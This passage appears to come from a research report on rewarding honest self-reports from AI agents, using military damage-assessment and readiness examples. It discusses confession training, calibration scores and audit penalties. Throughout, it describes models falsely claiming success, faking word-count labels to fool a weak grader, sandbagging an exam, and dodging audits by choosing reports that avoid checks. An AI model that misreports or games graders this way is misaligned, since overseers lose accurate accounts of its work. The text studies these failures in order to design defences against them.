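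This limit depends on the mix of strikes. If the set contained four destroyed targets for every survivor, the limit would rise to about 8.3b. With a reward between 1.67b and that level, the agent would at first become less honest about failed strikes, and it might stop reporting them honestly before it could recover. A developer might therefore add more failed strikes to the set. With four survivors for every destroyed target, the limit would fall to about 2.1b, which leaves little room between a reward that is too small and one that is too large.

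The code results suggest what too large a reward could do. At r = 5b, pr/b would be 3. If the agent then behaved like Qwen2.5-Coder-3B at that ratio, then out of 100 surviving targets and 100 destroyed ones, it would report 93 of the surviving targets and about 55 of the destroyed ones as survivors. A commander who ordered another strike after every such report would order about 148 strikes, about 55 of them needless. Each needless strike would use up a weapon and could endanger aircrew or nearby civilians.

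The commander could wait to order a repeat strike until a reviewer had accepted the imagery. This would prevent most of the needless strikes if reviewers almost never accepted images offered as proof that a destroyed target had survived. But a destroyed radar can sit under an intact roof, and a reviewer may take the image as proof that the radar still works. If reviewers accepted one such image in five, then at r = 5b a false report of survival would earn b on average, as much as the true report. At any higher r, the false report would earn more.

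A third option, such as "not yet known", would let the agent report weak evidence accurately. But if that report earned a fixed reward without proof, it could become the safe choice, and the math experiment shows how heavily a model can rely on such an option. Randomly auditing "destroyed" claims would instead lower the average reward for false ones.

### Why the measured thresholds do not carry over

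A developer could compare pr with b as a first check on a military reward, since the comparison is simple arithmetic. But the code models' ceiling of 2.2 depends on how undecided those models were and how strongly training on one kind of program affected the other. Both values would differ for another model, or for the same model with a different set of examples. The Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA), the Pentagon's research agency, funded the work, but the experiments included no military tasks.

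The acceptance rate would also be harder to interpret. Bottman and Oblomkov's checkers made essentially no mistakes, and a model could raise p by producing better evidence. Military reviewers may reject good evidence for reasons the agent cannot change. GAO, the audit office of the US Congress, reviewed Operation Desert Storm, the 1991 campaign against Iraq. It reported that defense officials acknowledged problems with damage assessment, including timeliness, accuracy, capacity and the assessment of functional damage. The review is decades old, but clouds or a shortage of surveillance flights would still lower p. If clouds reduced p from 0.6 to 0.2, the break-even reward would rise from 1.67b to 5b.

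Such rejections would also make the agent less likely to win the race. If most of them depended on the weather, the review would work much like the lottery, because better analysis would earn little more than worse analysis. A run that started below the threshold would then be more likely to collapse than the checked puzzle runs were. Training in a simulator with clear images could hide the problem until the developer moved the agent to field data.

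The break-even reward also depends on the training algorithm. Bottman and Oblomkov used GRPO without dividing by the standard deviation of the group's rewards. They calculated that dividing would lower the break-even reward on two-step puzzles from about 1.3b to about b, but did not train any models that way. The shift depends on group size and on how much success rates vary between puzzles, so a developer could not apply the same correction to strikes.

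Bottman and Oblomkov's models had at most 3.8 billion parameters and trained for no more than 200 steps, and many of the measured limits rest on one run. The puzzle and code models also began each answer with one of two verdicts, so Bottman and Oblomkov could treat the report as a single choice. But a damage assessment may say that a building has collapsed, that its radar is silent and that the crew may have moved the equipment beforehand. An agent could report the first two facts accurately and leave out the third, and a condition for choosing between "destroyed" and "survived" would not cover that omission.

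## OpenAI's confessions and a separate reward for honesty

When a single reward covers both the work and the report on it, a model can get a higher reward by falsely claiming success than by admitting failure. Manas Joglekar, Jeremy Chen, Gabriel Wu and colleagues at OpenAI tried to remove that incentive. They ask the model for a second report, called a confession, and reward that report only for honesty. OpenAI's *How confessions can keep language models honest* (2025) presents the method as a proof of concept, tested with relatively little computation and data.

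### How the training works

The model first answers a request as usual. A system message, an instruction from the developer rather than the user, then asks for a confession about that answer. In the confession, the model lists the instructions and goals the answer should have met, including unstated ones, and analyzes whether the answer met each one. It also lists any uncertainties and difficult judgment calls. A separate reward model scores the confession on how complete the list of instructions and goals is, how accurate the analysis is, and how well it covers the uncertainties.

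The GRPO recipes described earlier give every token of a rollout the same advantage. OpenAI instead applies the confession's reward only to the text of the confession, and the confession doesn't affect the reward for the answer. ML Safety Newsletter's *Training LLMs for Honesty via Confessions* reports that the researchers trained confessions 25 percent of the time. In those cases the model still did the task, but training rewarded only the confession.

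In the earlier example with invented scores, a judge gave a failed attempt 0.6 if it claimed success and 0.3 if it admitted failure. A developer who added an honesty bonus to that score would have to set it above 0.3 for the admission to earn more. With confessions, the model can claim success in its answer, keep the 0.6, and then earn the full confession reward by admitting that the claim was false. Confessing therefore doesn't lower the task reward, but falsely claiming success in the answer still earns 0.3 more than admitting failure there.

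The confession grader sees the user's request, the answer and the confession, according to *Teaching Models to Tell the Truth*, DeepLearning.AI's summary of the research. The grader has no verified label for whether the model complied. OpenAI considers this an advantage because a developer with such labels could penalize the violation directly.

These three texts are enough for some tasks. If the user asked for a 12-word sentence, the grader can count the words in the answer. But to check an agent's claim that it had read 240 proofs, the grader would also need the log of the agent's tool calls, because a one-page brief does not show which files the agent opened.

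### Results for GPT-5 Thinking

OpenAI trained a version of GPT-5 Thinking this way and tested it on tasks that differed from its training and were meant to provoke misbehavior. On average across the tests, the model broke its instructions and failed to confess in 4.4 percent of all cases. The share of violations it confessed to therefore depends on how often it broke its instructions. It would have confessed to about 91 percent of its violations if it had broken its instructions in half of the cases, but to only 56 percent if it had done so in a tenth of them.

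*Teaching Models to Tell the Truth* describes 12 tests, including one that asked for a program that ran in essentially zero time. Five of the tests measured hallucinations, meaning invented or false statements presented as fact. In 11 of the 12 tests, the model confessed to at least half of its violations.

| | Confessed to a hallucination | Did not confess to one |
|---|---|---|
| Hallucinated | 39.2% | 2.9% |
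| Did not hallucinate | 11.0% | 42.2% |

These four groups cover 95.3 percent of the answers. Within them, the model admitted about 93 percent of its hallucinations, but about 22 percent of its admissions were false.

False admissions would be a greater problem in ordinary use, where hallucinations should be less common than in tests designed to cause them. VentureBeat's *The truth serum for AI* suggests that a company could send an answer to a human reviewer whenever the confession indicates a violation. If 5 in 100 answers contained a hallucination and the model confessed at the same rates as in the tests, the reviewer would receive about 24 of every 100 answers, and about 20 of those 24 would contain no hallucination.

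The test results do not show how much of this candor came from the training. GPT-5 Thinking confessed fairly well when asked, even before any confession training. Barak, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Why We Are Excited About Confessions*, compared confessions before and after a newer version of the training. The training changed little in cases where the model had not misbehaved. When it had misbehaved, the trained model more often stated that it had failed a specific objective because of the misbehavior, and less often wrote that it was unsure whether the misbehavior had occurred.

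It helps a supervisor when a model moves from "unsure" to a clear admission, but the change may reflect more careful checking rather than a greater willingness to tell the truth. The tests were chosen to provoke misbehavior in the answer and gave the model no obvious reason to lie in the confession. A stronger test would start with a model that denies its misbehavior even when asked, then measure whether confession training changes that.

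### Whether admission is the easiest way to earn the reward

Barak and colleagues argue that a model that exploits the task grader usually won't exploit the confession grader too, because admitting a failure is easier than either doing the task or defending a lie about it. In their example, a model has a 10 percent chance of solving a programming problem and a 50 percent chance of fooling the grader with a cheat, so cheating earns more reward. A confession that denies the cheating might also fool its grader half the time. But the model can show exactly how it cheated, and if the confession grader accepts that evidence more than half the time, an honest confession earns more.

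OpenAI tested the argument by using the same weak model to grade both the answers and the confessions. In one task, the model being trained had to write a letter from a chef trying a new sport, with sentences alternating between 12 and 18 words. The grader was bad at counting. The model learned to write "(12)" or "(18)" after each sentence, whatever its length, and the grader often accepted the label.

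During training, the grader became worse at detecting wrong word counts in the answers. Yet the model's confessions became more accurate, and it eventually admitted nearly all of its failures. Its confessions were also highly accurate when it had complied, so it was not simply confessing every time. The confessions were probably easier for the weak grader to judge because they directed it to a particular sentence, whose words it could then count.

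This result supports the argument in the case of a task where the answer contains all the evidence. The team did not repeat the experiment without the confession reward, so the result does not separate the effect of that reward from the effect of the task training. A model that learns to cheat with false labels may also get better at describing the cheat, even if nobody rewards the description.

The argument also depends on which mistakes the grader makes. If the model estimates that it failed with probability m, admitting failure earns more on average than denying it when

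m × (v − q) > (1 − m) × (t − f)

The grader rewards a true admission with probability v, a false admission with probability f, a true denial with probability t, and a false denial with probability q. This simplifies the real scoring, which covers a list of objectives, and the values below are invented.

| Grader | v | q | t | f | Admission earns more when m is above |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equally good at catching false admissions and denials | 0.9 | 0.5 | 0.9 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
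| Misses most false denials | 0.9 | 0.8 | 0.9 | 0.5 | 0.8 |
| Misses most false admissions | 0.9 | 0.5 | 0.9 | 0.8 | 0.2 |

With the middle grader, a model that thought it was 70 percent likely to have failed would still get a higher reward by reporting success. With the last one, a model that thought it was only 30 percent likely to have failed would get a higher reward by confessing. A grader like that could produce false admissions like those in the hallucination tests, although honest doubt could produce them too.

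A grader that cannot tell whether a confession is true has v equal to f and q equal to t. If it also rewards admissions and denials equally often, the reward favors neither answer. If it rewards any denial 80 percent of the time and any admission 70 percent, the model will earn the most reward by denying failure every time. Reversing those rates would teach the model to admit failure every time. Advani's judges could barely distinguish false successes from true ones, so such a grader is a realistic possibility when the evidence is hard to interpret.

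OpenAI says one key assumption is that a truthful account backed by evidence is generally easier to produce than a coherent invention that gets past the judge. This assumption seems most plausible for a deliberate cheat that leaves visible evidence. A short false claim such as "I checked every file" is easy to invent, and a judge without the log has nothing to compare it with.

### Failures the model does not recognize

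According to OpenAI, almost all of the violations that the model failed to confess came from confusion, either because the instructions were ambiguous or because the model did not realize it had made a mistake. A model that believes an invented fact can answer every question in the confession sincerely and still report that it complied. By the definition used here, that is an honest error and not a misreport, but the supervisor receives the same false report.

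With better checking, a model could admit some of these errors. If it recounts the length of each sentence before it confesses, it will find wrong lengths that it missed while writing. But it cannot check a fact it has no way to look up, or the result of an action it cannot observe.

A confession can also leave out the most important fact. In one test, the model took an exam under a rule that penalized scores above 50 percent, which gave it a reason to sandbag, or deliberately do badly. VentureBeat quotes a confession from such a test: "The user wanted correct answers, but we sabotaged half of them." But in Barak and colleagues' newer training run, the rate of full confessions on the sandbagging test appeared to fall. They read the missed cases and found that most were borderline, with the model admitting that it had submitted wrong answers but not that it did so to stay below the limit.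 A supervisor who read only that admission might conclude that the model lacked the ability.

The fixed format contributes to this kind of gap. Barak and colleagues warn that a model may answer the developers' questions honestly and reveal nothing about problems they did not think to ask about. The model's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes before an answer, can contain such unexpected information. The researchers tested whether a monitor could detect influences on a model's answers, such as a hint in the prompt. In many cases the monitor did worse with the confession than with the chain of thought, but in others the confession helped. They consider these tests a poor match for the confession method, since being influenced by a hint is not necessarily wrongdoing.

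Confessions could still be useful if chains of thought become less informative. OpenAI found that the method worked on answers produced without a chain of thought. In its system card for GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI reports that the model is less likely than GPT-5.6 Sol to include incriminating information in its chain of thought, and says this underscores the need for other ways to audit models.

The model that writes a confession can also draw on the internal activations from its original answer, which an outside monitor reading the text cannot. Barak and colleagues had not tested whether this makes a difference. They propose asking models to write confessions about other models' transcripts as well as their own. If both kinds were equally accurate, a separate reviewer could do the same job.

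### Effects on the main answer

Separating the two rewards does not fully separate their effects, because both change the same model. *Split Personality Training* (2026) points out that confession training could in theory make the model worse at its tasks or create a tradeoff between ability and honesty. It proposes putting the honest reporter in an adapter, a small set of extra parameters that the developer switches off while the model writes its main answer, so that training the adapter cannot change that answer. OpenAI compared its model with a control trained without confessions, but its post gives no figure for any difference in the quality of the main answers.

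The more immediate limitation is that the main answer may still be misleading. VentureBeat reports that the model was significantly more likely to admit misbehavior in its confession than in its main answer. Someone who received only the chef's letter would still see the false word counts. A confession helps that person only if the developer requests one and shows it to them or acts on it.

*Split Personality Training* also describes work at Anthropic in which training models to be more honest in ordinary chat improved their self-reports. This would help readers who never see a confession, although the main answer would still be subject to all the other rewards. *A Concurrent Structured Record Mirrored the Prose It Accompanied* (2026) studied a compromise in which the prompt asks the model, without special training, to write a structured self-report in the same response as its answer. The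 record mirrored the prose, and a second report is of little use as a check if it repeats the first one's omissions.

A developer may want to use confessions to train away the misbehavior they reveal. ML Safety Newsletter warns that this could make confessions less effective, because training would select for both honest models that don't misbehave and dishonest models that do. If the developer cut the task reward whenever the model confessed to cheating, a model that cheated would get more reward by denying it than by admitting it. Rewarding claimed success has much the same effect, since a model that fails gets more reward by falsely claiming success than by reporting the failure.

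Even if the task reward never directly changed the text of the confession, training would favor whatever kind of cheating the model tends not to admit, perhaps because the model doesn't recognize it as cheating. A developer could avoid this by using confessions to find faults in the task grader and correcting the grader for every answer, whether or not the model confessed.

Barak and colleagues suggest adding confession training to every environment used to train a production model, which is possible because the grader needs no labels. The model would then practice confessing during ordinary work as well as in special tests of honesty. The grader would still need enough evidence in each environment.

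### Admissions that training no longer samples

A correct honesty reward can also fail if the model has stopped admitting failure. Every advantage is then zero, as in the earlier group where all eight rollouts claimed success, and there is no admission for training to reinforce.

When admissions are rare, the main problem is that few groups contain one. If each report has a 5 percent chance of admitting failure, about 34 percent of groups of eight will contain at least one admission. If the chance is 0.1 percent, fewer than 1 percent of groups will. A single admission that earns 1 while the other seven reports earn 0 has an advantage of +0.875, so training reinforces it strongly, but it may take a long time for one to appear.

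Feng and colleagues found this limit when they directly rewarded models for disclosing failure. On Countdown, where the model combines four numbers to reach a target, the reward could create or restore admissions of failure while the model could still plausibly produce them. They tested three versions of this training with a single random seed. In a small set of experiments on Python problems, the reward alone did not restore failure reports in models that had stopped producing them. None of these models' reports of failure matched the true test results.

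They also combined the reward with reference anchoring, a penalty for drifting away from the starting model. The combination could keep admissions among the sampled responses, but it did not reliably preserve accurate reports of failure when the task reward wrongly credited claims that a program had passed its tests.

A developer who adds an honesty reward early can therefore reinforce admissions that the model already makes. If the reward is added late, the developer may first need to train the model on written examples of admissions. Asking for a confession may also bring admissions back into the samples, since a model that omits a failure from its answer may still disclose it when asked directly. If the model also denies the failure in its confession in every rollout, a separate reward for confessions has no admissions to reinforce.

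## Scoring reports against independent checks

OpenAI's confession graders judge honesty by reading what the model wrote. If a developer can also find out what happened, the reward can depend on how well the report matches the outcome. For example, the developer can have the agent state a probability of success, then reward it by scoring that probability against the result.

### Paying for a stated probability

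Suppose an agent finishes a task and states the probability q that it succeeded. A checker later establishes the true outcome y, and the agent receives a reward of −(q − y)². This is the Brier score, a standard measure of forecasts, with its sign reversed so that higher is better. The reward ranges from −1, when the agent is certain and wrong, to 0, when it is certain and right.

If the chance of success on the agent's evidence is θ (theta), the expected payment is

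−θ(1 − q)² − (1 − θ)q² = −(q − θ)² − θ(1 − θ)

The choice of q affects the payment only through the squared distance between q and θ, so the payment is highest at q = θ. The table shows this for θ = 0.7.

| Stated q | Payment after success | Payment after failure | Average payment |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | −0.25 | −0.25 | −0.25 |
| 0.7 | −0.09 | −0.49 | −0.21 |
| 0.9 | −0.01 | −0.81 | −0.25 |
| 1.0 | 0 | −1 | −0.30 |

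A reward with this property is a proper scoring rule. A small change to the formula can remove the property. If the reward were −|q − y|, without the square, the same agent would average −0.42 for stating 0.7 and −0.30 for stating 1, so training would favor claiming certainty.

The property also depends on where y comes from. If y comes from the agent's own report, an agent that claims success with q = 1 receives the maximum score, 0, whatever happened. The Brier score then measures only whether the report is internally consistent.

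A record that the agent partly writes has a milder version of this fault. Suppose a maintenance agent states the probability that a truck works, and y comes from an inspector for half the trucks and from a database the agent maintains for the other half. If the agent marks a truck as repaired when the true chance that it works is 0.7, the record will show a working truck with probability 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.7 = 0.85. The agent then does best by stating 0.85, which gives it an average score of about −0.13, better than the −0.21 it could get under full inspection. It looks well calibrated against the record but overstates the chance that the truck works.

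### Adding the score to a reward for success

On its own, the Brier score pays for accurate reports and not for good work. An agent that fails on purpose and states q = 0 also receives the maximum. In *Beyond Binary Rewards*, Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025) therefore added the score to an ordinary reward for a correct answer:

reward = y − (q − y)²

An agent that reports its true chance of success (q = θ) earns θ − θ(1 − θ) = θ² on average. This is 0.49 when the chance is 0.7 and 0.64 when it is 0.8, so the agent gains by doing better work as well as by reporting accurately.

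Damani and colleagues trained a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model with GRPO to answer a question, discuss its uncertainty and state its confidence. They measured expected calibration error, the average gap between stated confidence and accuracy across groups of answers with similar confidence. One training set contained math problems. The other was adapted from HotpotQA, whose questions require facts from two paragraphs, by removing some of those paragraphs.

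| Trained on | Tested on | Accuracy, correctness reward → combined reward | Calibration error, correctness reward → combined reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| HotpotQA | HotpotQA | 63.0% → 62.1% | 0.37 → 0.03 |
| HotpotQA | Six other datasets | 53.9% → 56.2% | 0.46 → 0.21 |
| Math | Math | 72.9% → 72.7% | 0.26 → 0.10 |
| Math | Five other datasets | 52.5% → 50.9% | 0.49 → 0.25 |

The combined reward greatly improved calibration with little loss of accuracy. But on unfamiliar questions, confidence and accuracy still differed by about 21 percentage points on average. A defense agent trained in a simulator could be similarly miscalibrated in the field.

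If the Brier score has too much weight, an agent can score higher by deliberately answering wrong than by trying. With a weight of k, an honest agent that is correct with probability θ averages θ − kθ(1 − θ). At k = 2 and θ = 0.3 that is −0.12, whereas a wrong answer given with zero confidence scores 0. When k is 1 or less, a deliberately wrong answer never scores higher on average than an honest attempt.

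Tan, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *On the effectiveness of reward functions in reinforcement learning for confidence calibration*, tested this on a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model. When the Brier score was the whole reward, accuracy fell almost to zero on all four datasets. When they added a correctness reward but gave the Brier score a weight of 2, the damage varied by dataset. Accuracy on the hardest questions in a modified HotpotQA was 9.6 percent, compared with 21.0 percent under a correctness reward alone, and some responses were just "Unknown" with a confidence of 0. The model almost entirely stopped attempting answers on one of the two math datasets but was barely affected on the other. With a weight of 1, accuracy stayed close to its level under the correctness reward alone.

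### Forecasts over many steps

These models stated their confidence in an answer they had just written, but an agent's success may depend on dozens of actions. In *Can an Agent Learn to Predict Its Own Failure?*, Hathidara (2026) had a 7-billion-parameter agent state at every step the probability that its whole attempt would succeed, and scored each statement against the outcome. The agent worked in ALFWorld, a text simulation of household tasks, where it succeeded in about 20 percent of attempts.

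Calibration error fell from 0.42 to between 0.05 and 0.12, depending on the reward version, and the success rate barely changed. Much of the improvement came from learning that success was rare. Only 5.7 percent of steps belonged to successful attempts, and the agent's average confidence fell from about 48 percent to between 8 and 16 percent. An agent that stated 5.7 percent confidence every time would have almost no calibration error, but a supervisor couldn't use its reports to tell which attempts had failed.

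Training somewhat improved the agent's ability to tell successful attempts from failed ones. Among the most confident tenth of its statements from the first three steps, 49 percent came from successful attempts before training and 56 to 66 percent did afterward. Mostly, the agent had become better at recognizing which tasks it would fail. Its ability to distinguish a good attempt from a bad one at the same task did not detectably improve in ALFWorld, although it did in the early steps of a second environment, TextWorld.

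That limits how much such training could help with battle damage assessment. An agent might learn that strikes on hardened shelters often fail and still be unable to tell whether a particular strike failed. Final reports should be easier than these forecasts, because the agent has seen more by then, but Hathidara did not test them.

### A readiness audit

Armed forces would rarely have the resources to check every report independently. They could check a random sample and penalize any false reports they find. The readiness example below is an inference with invented numbers.

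Suppose an agent reports each unit as "ready" or "not ready". A false "ready" gains 1 over an honest "not ready". Inspectors audit a tenth of all reports and always detect a false one, in which case the agent loses the gain and pays a penalty L. A false report earns, on average,

0.9 × 1 − 0.1 × L

This is below zero only if the penalty L exceeds 9. If audits catch just half of the false reports they examine, the chance of detection falls to 0.05, and L must exceed 19.

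*Toward Explanatory Equilibrium* (2026) gives a general condition of this kind, which also includes the cost of producing each report. Suppose training deducts 0.2 for the time an honest agent spends counting trucks, and a dishonest agent skips the count. The penalty must then exceed 11. (The inequality printed in the paper has the signs of the two costs reversed, but its expected payoffs lead to this result.)

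These limits apply to an agent that is certain the unit is not ready. If the agent is uncertain, "ready" might be true and earn 1. With a penalty of 10, a false "ready" averages −0.1, so the agent still gains by reporting "ready" whenever it estimates the chance of readiness at above about 9 percent. That cutoff rises to 67 percent with a penalty of 29 and 90 percent with a penalty of 99. A developer who raised the penalty to 99 to be safe could therefore teach the agent to report "not ready" for a unit that is 85 percent likely to be ready.

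If the agent reports a probability, the developer doesn't have to set a cutoff through the penalty. The developer can give a reward of −(q − y)² for each audited report and zero for the rest. If inspectors choose the sample at random, the expected reward is divided by ten but still peaks at q = θ. The commander can then decide what action a 70 percent chance of readiness justifies.

This works only if nothing else in the reward favors a high reported probability, q. Suppose a readiness metric also pays the agent q for every unit, and the developer multiplies the Brier score by a weight w. If the agent's actual estimate is θ, its best report is θ + 5/w, up to a maximum of 1. With a weight of 10, an agent that puts the chance of readiness at 0.5 would do best to report 1. The developer would need a weight of 100 to keep the overstatement to 5 percentage points.

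### Rare penalties in a group of eight

A penalty can be large enough on average to outweigh the gain from misreporting and still train the model poorly. If inspectors audit 10 percent of reports at random, the chance that they audit none of eight false reports is 0.9⁸, or 43 percent. If those eight form a GRPO group, every advantage is then zero. If inspectors audit one and the penalty is 10, the seven undetected reports each receive an advantage of about +1.4, even though they are also false.

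If four reports in a group are false and four are honest, there is a 66 percent chance that inspectors audit none of the false ones. Each false report then gets +0.5 and each honest one gets −0.5. Occasional large penalties outweigh this advantage in the long run, since the penalty of 10 is above the limit of 9, but honest reports could become rare before enough penalties occur.

Dividing by the standard deviation, as the original GRPO does, makes the problem much worse. In an unaudited group, the four false reports then receive a total advantage of +4. In a group where inspectors catch one of them, the total is only about −1, because the penalty also raises the standard deviation. For groups split four to four, no penalty, however large, would make training favor honesty on average. Raising the audit rate or leaving out the division would help.

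An experiment on audits during training supports the same conclusion. *Rent-Seeking Language Models* (Wang, Du and colleagues, 2026) trained a small Qwen model to answer general requests, usually with rewards from a weak reward model. In random audits, a stronger pair of reward models also scored the answer, and the model was penalized if the weak one had overrated it by more than a set margin. Wang and colleagues varied the audit rate and adjusted the penalty so that the audit rate multiplied by the penalty stayed constant. They did not divide by the standard deviation. Two judge models then compared the trained model's answers with those it gave before reinforcement learning.

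| Audit rate | Size of fine | Most negative advantage | Judges preferred the trained model |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | None | −1.3 | 66.6% |
| 2% | 50 | −28.7 | 67.2% |
| 20% | 5 | −7.5 | 71.4% |

Rare audits with severe fines did barely better than no audits. Wang and colleagues attribute part of the difference between rare and more frequent audits to extreme advantage values, which let a few fined answers dominate an update. More frequent audits also gave the model more scores from the stronger reward models, but auditing at a 5 percent rate without a fine raised the preference rate by only 1.4 points. The experiment measured the quality of answers, not the truth of reports, so it supports the arithmetic only by analogy.

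### Late, missing and unrepresentative outcomes

When a strike's true effect takes weeks to establish, a developer could store the agent's reports and train on them once the outcomes are known. Hathidara similarly trained on recorded attempts, and stated confidence then predicted success better in all three environments. But in two of them, a simple predictor that used only the step number and the length of the agent's output did at least as well.

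The developer may never observe some outcomes, such as a unit's performance in its full wartime mission. It could leave reports about those outcomes out of the reward and ask for narrower claims that someone can check. For example, "the radar will not transmit in the next 48 hours" is easier to score than "the radar is destroyed", although a commander may care more about the second claim.

If the missing outcomes differ from the known ones, the score will be biased. Suppose 100 strikes destroy 80 targets. Analysts later confirm the outcome for half of the surviving targets, because surviving radars often transmit signals that can be detected, but for only a tenth of the destroyed ones. The scored sample then contains 10 survivors and 8 destroyed targets. An agent that cannot tell the strikes apart would learn to state a 44 percent chance of destruction when the true figure is 80 percent.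 Confirming the outcomes of a random selection of strikes would remove this bias, but a commander would have to assign surveillance flights to targets that no longer seem important.

What an agent reports can also make audits unrepresentative. *Optimally Auditing Adversarial Agents* (2026) models an auditor who sets a separate audit probability for each possible report. This can save money. If 400 of 1,000 units report "ready" and inspectors can make 100 visits, visiting only those units raises their audit rate from 10 to 25 percent and lowers the required penalty from 9 to 3. But an agent could then avoid every inspection by reporting "not ready".

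*How the Audit Rule Shapes Faithful Factor Explanations in LLMs* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) analyzes how a model can avoid being checked by changing what it reports. The model reports how much each part of a prompt influenced its answer, and a checker alters a few parts to see whether the answer changes. The reports are graded with a Brier score. Suppose a part truly changes the answer half the time and the checker alters it three times. Even a truthful report of 0.5 receives an average penalty of about 0.08, because three trials give a noisy estimate. If the checker tests parts in proportion to their reported influence, a model that reports zero for everything faces no tests and receives no penalty.

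A bonus for each reported influence that the checker tests doesn't solve this, since the model can then raise its reward by inventing influences. Zhang and colleagues propose reserving some tests for parts chosen without regard to the report, so that truthful reporting earns a higher reward than reporting nothing. When they told five commercial models the payoffs, the models switched almost completely between suppression and truthful reporting as the audit rule changed. This shows that models can follow such incentives when told about them, but the experiment did not train models on them. For readiness, the equivalent would be to send some inspectors to randomly chosen units, regardless of what the units had reported, and to penalize a false "not ready" as well.

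Wang and colleagues also tried auditing suspicious answers, meaning those on which two reward models disagreed by more than a set amount. These audits worked about as well per audit as random ones. But as the model changed, the audit rate rose from 5 to 8.2 percent, and there was a faint sign that the model had learned to stay just below the threshold. The difference from random audits could have been due to chance.

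### Agents that choose their own missions

An agent that can choose its missions can also raise its score by choosing favorable ones. The Brier score alone averages −θ(1 − θ) for an honest agent, which is about −0.05 for a mission with a 95 percent chance of success and −0.24 for one with a 60 percent chance. A nearly hopeless mission scores as well as a nearly certain one. With the combined reward, the averages for the same two missions are 0.90 and 0.36, so the agent does best by taking the easier one. Damani and colleagues proved that their reward favors the best answer to a given question, but the proof doesn't cover an agent that picks its own questions.

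A developer can largely avoid this by assigning the missions. GRPO compares rollouts of the same task, so the difficulty of an assigned mission cancels out. Difficulty does not cancel if the agent can narrow the mission during the rollout, for example by assessing only the targets with clear imagery. The developer would then need to score every assigned target, including those the agent left out.

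### Checkers that accuse honest agents

So far the checker has never mistaken a true report for a false one. *Easy to Catch a Liar, Hard to Clear an Honest One* (Nik Khah, 2026) tests whether language models can meet that standard when they have decisive evidence. A model reads the log of a simple game in which each round is a choice between two options, one of which pays a point, and a source reports the result. After four rounds, the payouts may swap, the source may start reporting the opposite of every result, both may happen, or neither may. The model also receives a verified record of one later round. If the record matches the source's report for that round, the source is honest. Otherwise, the source has been lying in every round after the fourth.

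Three models with 32 to 72 billion parameters identified a lying source in 93 to 100 percent of cases. They did much worse with honest sources.

| Model | Accused an honest source, payouts unchanged | Accused an honest source, payouts swapped |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen 32B | 16% | 24% |
| Qwen 72B | 38% | 58% |
| Llama 70B | 26% | 48% |

Irrelevant details affected these errors. The Qwen models accused honest sources more often when the record concerned round 6 instead of round 5, and Llama's verdict depended more on which letter stood for "honest". Before the runs, Nik Khah set rules for discounting unreliable results. Applied strictly, these rules discount three of the four rates for the two larger models, leaving only the 38 percent. Qwen 72B answered those cases perfectly when the prompt stated the answer, so it could understand the question. The models had to reply with a single letter and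 might do better if they could reason first.

Errors of this kind would change the readiness example. Suppose a model did the auditing and caught every false report, but also flagged as false 38 percent of the honest "ready" reports it checked. A truthful "ready" would then average 0.962 − 0.038L, where L is the penalty. That is 0.58 with a penalty of 10, but −0.14 with a penalty of 29, at which point the agent would earn more by reporting ready units as "not ready". For honest reporting to earn the most, the penalty would have to lie between 9 and about 25.

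When the report and the record give numbers in the same format, a program can compare them without these errors, and a developer could keep language models for cases that need interpretation. A model may also detect that a source is lying and still follow its report. In a separate question about the same game, Nik Khah asked which of two new options would pay. The Qwen models followed the source's report more than 80 percent of the time, even in games where they had correctly said that the source was lying.

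### The independence of the record

A checker adds little if its record comes from the agent it is checking. A second agent that runs on the same model may share the first one's mistakes, even if it can't see the first one's report. Wang and colleagues found that reward models built from the same model family as the model in training rated its answers 0.10 to 0.17 standard deviations higher than reward models from other families did. Training did not exploit the related reward models more than the others, so the shared origin added a fixed bias.

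Access to the facts made more difference. Wang and colleagues tested models trained against reward models that could not verify facts. Switching from one such reward model to another changed the fault without removing it. Models trained against one reward model invented details about nonexistent studies, towns and companies in 97 to 100 percent of tests. Models trained against another, from a different family, left 67 or 98 percent of ordinary factual questions unanswered.

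For a military agent, independence would mean that someone other than the agent collects the evidence and chooses which cases to check. An inspector meets this standard by counting trucks, but not by reading the agent's database. The inspector's incentives matter too, since an inspector who answers to the unit's commander may have the same reason to prefer a good rating.

US law has long applied a similar principle to major weapons programs by barring a contractor's employees from conducting the operational test of its system, except in jobs they would also do in combat. Such a test can show how an agent reports at the time, but it doesn't supply the records for later training, and that training could still teach the agent to misreport.
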